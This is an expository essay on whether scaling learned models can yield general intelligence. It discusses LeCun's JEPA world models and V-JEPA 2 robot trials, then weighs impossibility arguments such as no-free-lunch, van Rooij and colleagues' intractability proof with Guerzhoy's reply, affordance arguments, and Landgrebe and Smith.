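LeCun thinks the field should start from predicting the physical world instead of language. He often points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that her optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as the text used to train a large LLM. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the comparison exaggerates how much she learns from it, but she does learn without reading that unsupported cups fall.

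In "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022), Yann LeCun proposed giving machines a world model, which predicts what will happen next and how different actions would change it. He argued that the model shouldn't predict every pixel. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, and a robot doesn't need that information to cross a garden. His design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns each image into a list of numbers and predicts the numbers for the next image, which lets training drop details that can't be predicted.

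The risk is that the network learns to give every image the same numbers, which would make its predictions perfectly accurate but useless, because the numbers would contain no information about the image. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's colleagues at Meta published in June 2025, guards against this by taking the target numbers from a second, slowly changing copy of the network.

V-JEPA 2 first trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The team then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach a version of it how actions change what the camera sees. To plan, the robot searches for the actions that minimise

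distance(predicted numbers after the actions, numbers for a picture of the goal)

The program takes the first action, looks again and repeats the search. The method therefore combines brute-force search with training, which supplies the model that the program searches.

The team tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. In ten tries per task in each laboratory, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and a box 65%. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with four minutes for a model that generated video, which supports LeCun's point about wasted effort. But somebody had to supply pictures of the goal and the intermediate stages, and the team had to find a camera position that worked. Moving a cup across a table is also much simpler than cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen.

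Those who build on language and video models can reply that people want to give robots goals in words. A family can ask for a tidy kitchen, but can't photograph it before anyone has tidied it. Web data also helped π0.5 recognise objects it had never handled. π0.7 does better on some tasks when an image generator gives it pictures of the near future. Its training recordings showed food going from the fridge to the microwave but never back. When Ai and colleagues asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the generated pictures were critical to its success. This supports LeCun's view that robots benefit from predicting the results of their actions, but not his view that the predictions need to be abstract. However, the generator draws only a few images every few seconds, so it avoids much of the computation needed to predict every frame.

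Since then, the abstract approach has produced a scaling law of its own. *RoboJEPA* (2026) found that its models' prediction error L fell predictably with computation C, both on recordings from a real robot and in simulation:

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

When γ is zero, this is an ordinary power law. Letting the exponent change with C made the forecasts for held-out models two to three times as accurate. That is a good reason to train larger models of this kind, but the law describes prediction error, so it has the same gap as the others. The language and video models have the stronger results in real homes so far, but they have also had more robot data. A fair comparison would train both kinds of model on the same recordings and test them in the same unfamiliar kitchens.

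## Can it be proved that scaling will never be enough?

Researchers can compare today's robots by testing them in unfamiliar kitchens, but they can't yet test the robots that companies might one day train on a thousand times as much data. Some critics see no need to wait for such tests, arguing that more data and computation could never produce general ability, or even that no computer could have it. If one of these arguments were sound, rising test scores would be little reason to expect scaling to produce general ability.

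### The landing light and the no-free-lunch theorem

A light on a landing has one switch at the top of the stairs and one at the bottom. A new tenant finds that the light is off when both switches are down and on when exactly one is up, but she hasn't tried both up. Each of the four settings could leave the light on or off, so there are 2⁴, or 16, possible wirings, and two of them fit what she has seen.

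| Switches | Wiring A | Wiring B |
|---|---|---|
| Both down | off | off |
| Only the top one up | on | on |
| Only the bottom one up | on | on |
| Both up | on | off |

If she predicts "on", she is right under wiring A and wrong under wiring B, and the reverse is true if she predicts "off". Whatever she had seen in the first three settings, two wirings would still fit, and they would disagree about the fourth. So if all 16 wirings are equally likely, every way of predicting is right half the time.

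The general version is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. Averaged over every possible problem, all learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen. For example, ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and a learner that had seen 1,023 of them would, on average, do no better than a coin toss on the last. A critic can argue from this that a general system is impossible, because it would have to beat guessing on all problems.

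But the tenant should predict "off". Electricians wire a landing light so that either switch always changes it, and they have no use for most of the other wirings. The theorem gives every wiring the same weight, and nearly all of them have no pattern. It takes 1,024 bits to write down a ten-switch wiring in full, and fewer than one in 16 million of these wirings can be described in under 1,000 bits. Neither people nor machines could learn much about the rest without trying every setting, so the theorem can't explain why people would be general and computers wouldn't.

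Real problems are not a random sample of all possible problems. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a good model exists for any particular function a computer can calculate, even though no model is best on an arbitrary one. A method's success depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions that make it favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, seem to learn easily from photographs because their design suits photographs. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) also lists settings in which some methods perform better than others on average, including coevolution, where competitors develop against each other.

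The theorem does rule out a learner that needs no assumptions. The case for scaling therefore depends on whether a large network's assumptions suit the tasks people care about. The theorem can't settle that, because it averages over all possible worlds, and the answer depends on those tasks in this world.

### A proof about learning to behave like a person

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims a proof about one problem, learning from data to behave like a human. In its thought experiment, an engineer called Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and can use any machine learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it, b. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and n is the maximum length of a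 situation.

Ingenia has to find a program A, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all behaviours, and Bₛ contains the ones a person might show in situation s. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. Suppose a dinner guest has knocked over her wine, and five of 100 possible responses are human-like. A random choice succeeds 5% of the time, so a program that succeeds 6% of the time could be good enough. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia is also allowed to fail on most of her attempts to find a program.

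Van Rooij and colleagues claim that even this easy version is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². When n is 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, too many steps for any computer.

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples, each a string labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some efficient program below a given size predicts every label correctly, or no program below that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so different. Results like this rest on assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

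1. Suppose a fast method, M, could solve Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run M on the samples several times, and test each program it produces on fresh samples.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

M will very probably find a program that does better than a coin flip if a perfect program exists, and can't find one otherwise. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. No method can do that, so M can't exist.

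If the proof holds, it rules out much more than scaling, because M could be any way of learning from human data. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human in easy tests but goes wrong in an exponentially large number of situations. They argue that building separate models of language, reasoning and perception wouldn't help, because a quick way to build and combine them would also solve the whole problem quickly.

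But the proof wouldn't rule out a very capable machine that isn't human-like. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games and became stronger than any person, and a system could run a warehouse even if it didn't react to spilled wine the way a guest would.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the proof goes wrong when it moves from one problem to the other. M is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it samples from any distribution that a computer can generate quickly. M might fail on those but still be excellent at learning from human behaviour.

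Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, has to reflect the rules of chess. The appendix to the proof requires M to succeed "regardless of the distribution", and Guerzhoy agrees that the proof can work under that requirement. But the proof is then about learning any function from examples, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions can't be learned this way.

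He also shows that the same reasoning would rule out things machines can already do. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, every step of the proof works as well as before, yet networks learned to label those photographs well over a decade ago. The same steps would also "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which takes little more than averaging some numbers.

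A defender of the proof could try to repair it by finding some part of human behaviour that is as hard as Perfect-vs-Chance. People can follow a procedure that scrambles a message so well that nobody can work out the rule from the results. Suppose a clerk encrypts notes with a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers that she never reuses. No learner could predict what she will write without seeing the pad, but neither could her colleagues, and that doesn't make them less intelligent. If she works on paper and the data include her intermediate steps, the learning problem may become much easier. If she is following a well-known procedure, the training data may also contain a program for it.

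To repair the proof, someone would have to find behaviour that matters and is impossible to learn, define "human-like" in exact mathematical terms, and show that no inductive bias makes the problem easy. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour.

Even a repaired proof would only describe how the difficulty of learning behaviour grows as situations get longer without limit. People deal with situations of limited length, and an engineer couldn't use the proof to calculate how difficult learning is at that length.

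Ingenia's standard is also so low that LLMs seem to pass it easily in the situations people have tried. Very few 100-character strings are sensible answers to a dinner invitation, but an LLM nearly always produces a sensible one. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. Hard tests show differences, such as a model advising a man who wants to wash his car to walk to the car wash, but a model can differ from people in many ways and still do far better than chance.

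The reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, then sorted well-known objections to LLMs by the kind of limit they involve, such as problems that no computer can solve or that take too long to solve. He found that surprisingly many depend on whether a model can learn something from a feasible amount of data. LeCun, for example, says that LLMs lack a world model. A large enough network could represent one, so the question is whether it can learn one from text. Such objections may be right, but experiments are needed to find out.

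### Can anybody list the uses of a paper clip?

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue from biology instead. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), they discuss affordances, the things an object lets somebody do. In one example, a robot has to open coconuts, and its only tool is an engine block it has been using as a paperweight. A person might think of smashing the coconuts against the block, but they argue that the robot can think of this only if its program already allows for it.

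Their argument starts from the claim that an object's uses depend on who has it, what they want and what else is nearby. The uses therefore have no natural order or definite number, and no rule can list them all. An algorithm can only choose among possibilities that are already defined for it. They conclude that no algorithm can find all the uses of an object, and that a machine running on algorithms can't have the general intelligence of a living thing.

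A program could make a list by printing every possible text of up to 200 characters, including "straighten a paper clip and push it into the hole in the phone." Nobody has a rule for telling which of those texts describe things that work, but someone can pick a promising idea and try it.

People can't list all the uses of an object either. In 1900 nobody could have known that a paper clip would open the SIM tray of a phone. Someone who needs to change her SIM card today looks in a drawer for something thin and stiff, without running through everything a paper clip can do. General ability requires finding one use that is good enough when it is needed, and an argument about complete lists doesn't show that a machine can't do that.

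The premise about defined possibilities fits SHRDLU, whose programmer decided what it could do with a block, but it fits an LLM less well. Engineers fix the set of tokens, but that limits what the model can propose only as much as the alphabet limits what people can write. Most of the uses an LLM suggests for an object may come from the model's training text, so a fair test would need objects and problems that nobody has written about.

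Roli and colleagues make another argument that these replies don't answer. They argue that a living thing has goals of its own because it has to keep itself alive, and that objects matter to it because of those goals, whereas a machine gets its goals from people. This may be a good reason to doubt that a machine would look for new uses for objects without being asked, as an open-ended system might have to. But if a kitchen robot found a new way to open a jar because its owner was hungry, that would still count as finding a new use, even though the goal came from the owner.

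### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith draw an even stronger conclusion in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Their argument has four premises:

- A machine with general intelligence would have to emulate human intelligence, or at least match what it achieves in the world.
- Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and body.
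- Nobody can model such a system mathematically with enough accuracy to emulate it.
- A computer can only run mathematical models.

They call a system complex when its parts and the ways those parts interact can change as it runs, and when what happens depends heavily on context. A jet engine has thousands of parts, but it isn't complex in this sense, because engineers know what the parts are and how they interact. A family argument is complex because each remark changes what the next one will mean, so a joke that would have ended the quarrel on Monday makes it worse on Tuesday.

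This is a serious problem for the training method because no set of recordings, however large, represents future arguments if the people arguing keep changing. Landgrebe and Smith have in effect given a reason why some environments can never be closed.

Rough predictions can still be useful. The atmosphere is chaotic, so nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon three months from now, but tomorrow's forecast is good enough for deciding whether to hang out the washing. A daughter can calm her father down during an argument without an exact model of his brain. She knows roughly what upsets him, and she changes her approach when it fails. A world that keeps changing may require a machine to keep learning, as Sutton and Javed conclude from their big world hypothesis, but that doesn't mean the machine must fail.

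The argument also depends heavily on the word "emulate". A dishwasher cleans plates without copying the movements of an arm. Similarly, if a machine only has to match what people achieve, it may not need an exact model of the human system that achieves it. Landgrebe and Smith would then have to show that no simpler process could achieve the same results.

Landgrebe and Smith's book, published a few months before ChatGPT, argues that machines won't master human language. Today's LLMs hold long conversations on almost any subject without an exact model of anyone's brain, so the lack of such a model prevents less than the book suggests. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that fluent text isn't mastery, and whether LLMs have mastered language does depend on the standard.

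Landgrebe and Smith could also fall back on the view that brains don't compute at all. Guerzhoy treats arguments that human language isn't a computational process separately, and says they are hard to express formally. Nobody has therefore turned them into a proof, though they could still be correct.

### Is AI short of theory rather than data?

Other critics accept that a machine could be generally intelligent but think current training methods won't produce one. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, argues that progress towards AGI is limited by theory, not by data or scale. He builds on the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch. In their view, people guess at explanations that go beyond what they have observed (conjecture) and then look for faults in them (criticism), rather than extracting explanations from observations.

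Thomas uses a standard result about causation to show the limits of observation. Suppose a landlord has records of thousands of flats. Half have a dehumidifier, and 80% of those have mould, compared with 20% of the others. The records fit at least three explanations, which lead to different predictions about what would happen if he put a dehumidifier in every flat.

| Explanation | Flats with mould if every flat had a dehumidifier |
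|---|---|
| The machines somehow cause mould | 80% |
| Tenants buy the machines because they have mould | 50% |
| Leaking roofs cause mould and also lead tenants to buy machines | 50% |

Under the last two explanations, the machines have no effect on mould. A million more records of the same kind wouldn't help the landlord choose, because all three explanations predict the same records. He needs either an assumption about causes or an experiment, such as putting machines in randomly chosen flats.

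This is a sound reason to doubt that a model can learn everything by watching. But the text that LLMs train on includes explanations as well as passive records, and reports of what happened when somebody moved the dehumidifier. Agents can also run experiments, as GPT-6 Astra did when it pressed keys to find out what they did in an unfamiliar game. The essay *Caging AI* makes a claim similar to Thomas's, that AGI can't innovate about things independent of human knowledge without external experiments. People need experiments for that too, so the sensible conclusion is that a machine needs to be able to experiment.

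Thomas argues separately that LLMs can consider only a limited range of ideas. A pocket calculator contains knowledge of arithmetic but can never come up with a new kind of calculation, and he thinks LLMs are similar. Once engineers fix the network's design, set of tokens and context length, they have defined a family of possible models. Training picks one member of that family and can't enlarge it, so if no member can correct a certain error, further training won't help.

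The comparison with a calculator understates how large the family is. Thomas himself says that adding external memory changes the family, and the harness around an agent can supply that memory. An agent that can keep notes, and write and run programs, can try out hypotheses that nobody built in. Thomas could object that engineers, not the system, made this change. That is true, but people can think of new things even though they didn't design their own brains.

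His definitions are also demanding. He defines an AGI as a system that can create and improve explanatory knowledge without limit, and he counts something as learning only if it lasts in the system's internal state. By these definitions, today's models can be highly competent but have little intelligence. He calls the definitions conventions, not findings. A system that doesn't meet them could still do a company's accounts, book its travel and catch duplicate charges from suppliers.

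### What evolution shows

Thomas says that natural selection creates knowledge, such as how to build an eye, but not explanations. This works against his case, because natural selection produced people, who do explain things. A process that neither makes conjectures nor criticises them can therefore produce a mind that does both, and training might be another such process.

Evolution is the best evidence that general intelligence needs no designer who understands it. Offspring varied at random, some left more descendants than others, and over a very long time this produced humans, who can play chess, mend roofs and comfort a friend, though nobody specified those tasks in advance. Anyone who says that blind trial and error can't produce general ability has to explain why it did in evolution.

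Guerzhoy uses this against arguments from intractability. He says that if Earth is a physical system and producing creatures with human language is intractable, then either something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth or P = NP. P = NP is the claim that whenever a computer can quickly check a solution to a problem, it can also quickly find one. Most computer scientists think it is false, but he would sooner doubt them than believe that such an unlikely event happened.

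He makes the choice starker than it is. A problem can be intractable in general and still have many easy cases, as he himself argues against van Rooij and colleagues. Earth is a single case of a fixed size, so its history can't show that P = NP. The simplest explanation may be that producing creatures who talk was never intractable, at least under the conditions on Earth, and that would still weaken the sceptics' case.

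Luck may also have played a part in the evolution of intelligence. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, so its evolution on Earth doesn't show how often evolution produces it.

Evolution also doesn't refute Landgrebe and Smith, because it made minds out of living cells, and they deny that a computer could do what those cells do. Arguing from evolution to AI requires the further premise that a computer can reproduce whatever it is about brains that matters for intelligence. Many scientists accept that premise, but evolution doesn't prove it.

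That history also doesn't show that present methods will succeed at an affordable cost. Evolution took roughly four billion years and a whole planet of organisms. Engineers have large advantages over it, because they can start from what people have already written, and backpropagation works out how to adjust every weight, whereas natural selection mostly depends on which animals had young. But organisms lived or died in the real world instead of predicting text, and nobody can put everything they faced into a data set. These differences could mean that general intelligence needs far fewer resources to build than it did to evolve, or that present methods leave out something essential. A company can't learn from the example of evolution which of these is true, or how much more computation it would have to buy.
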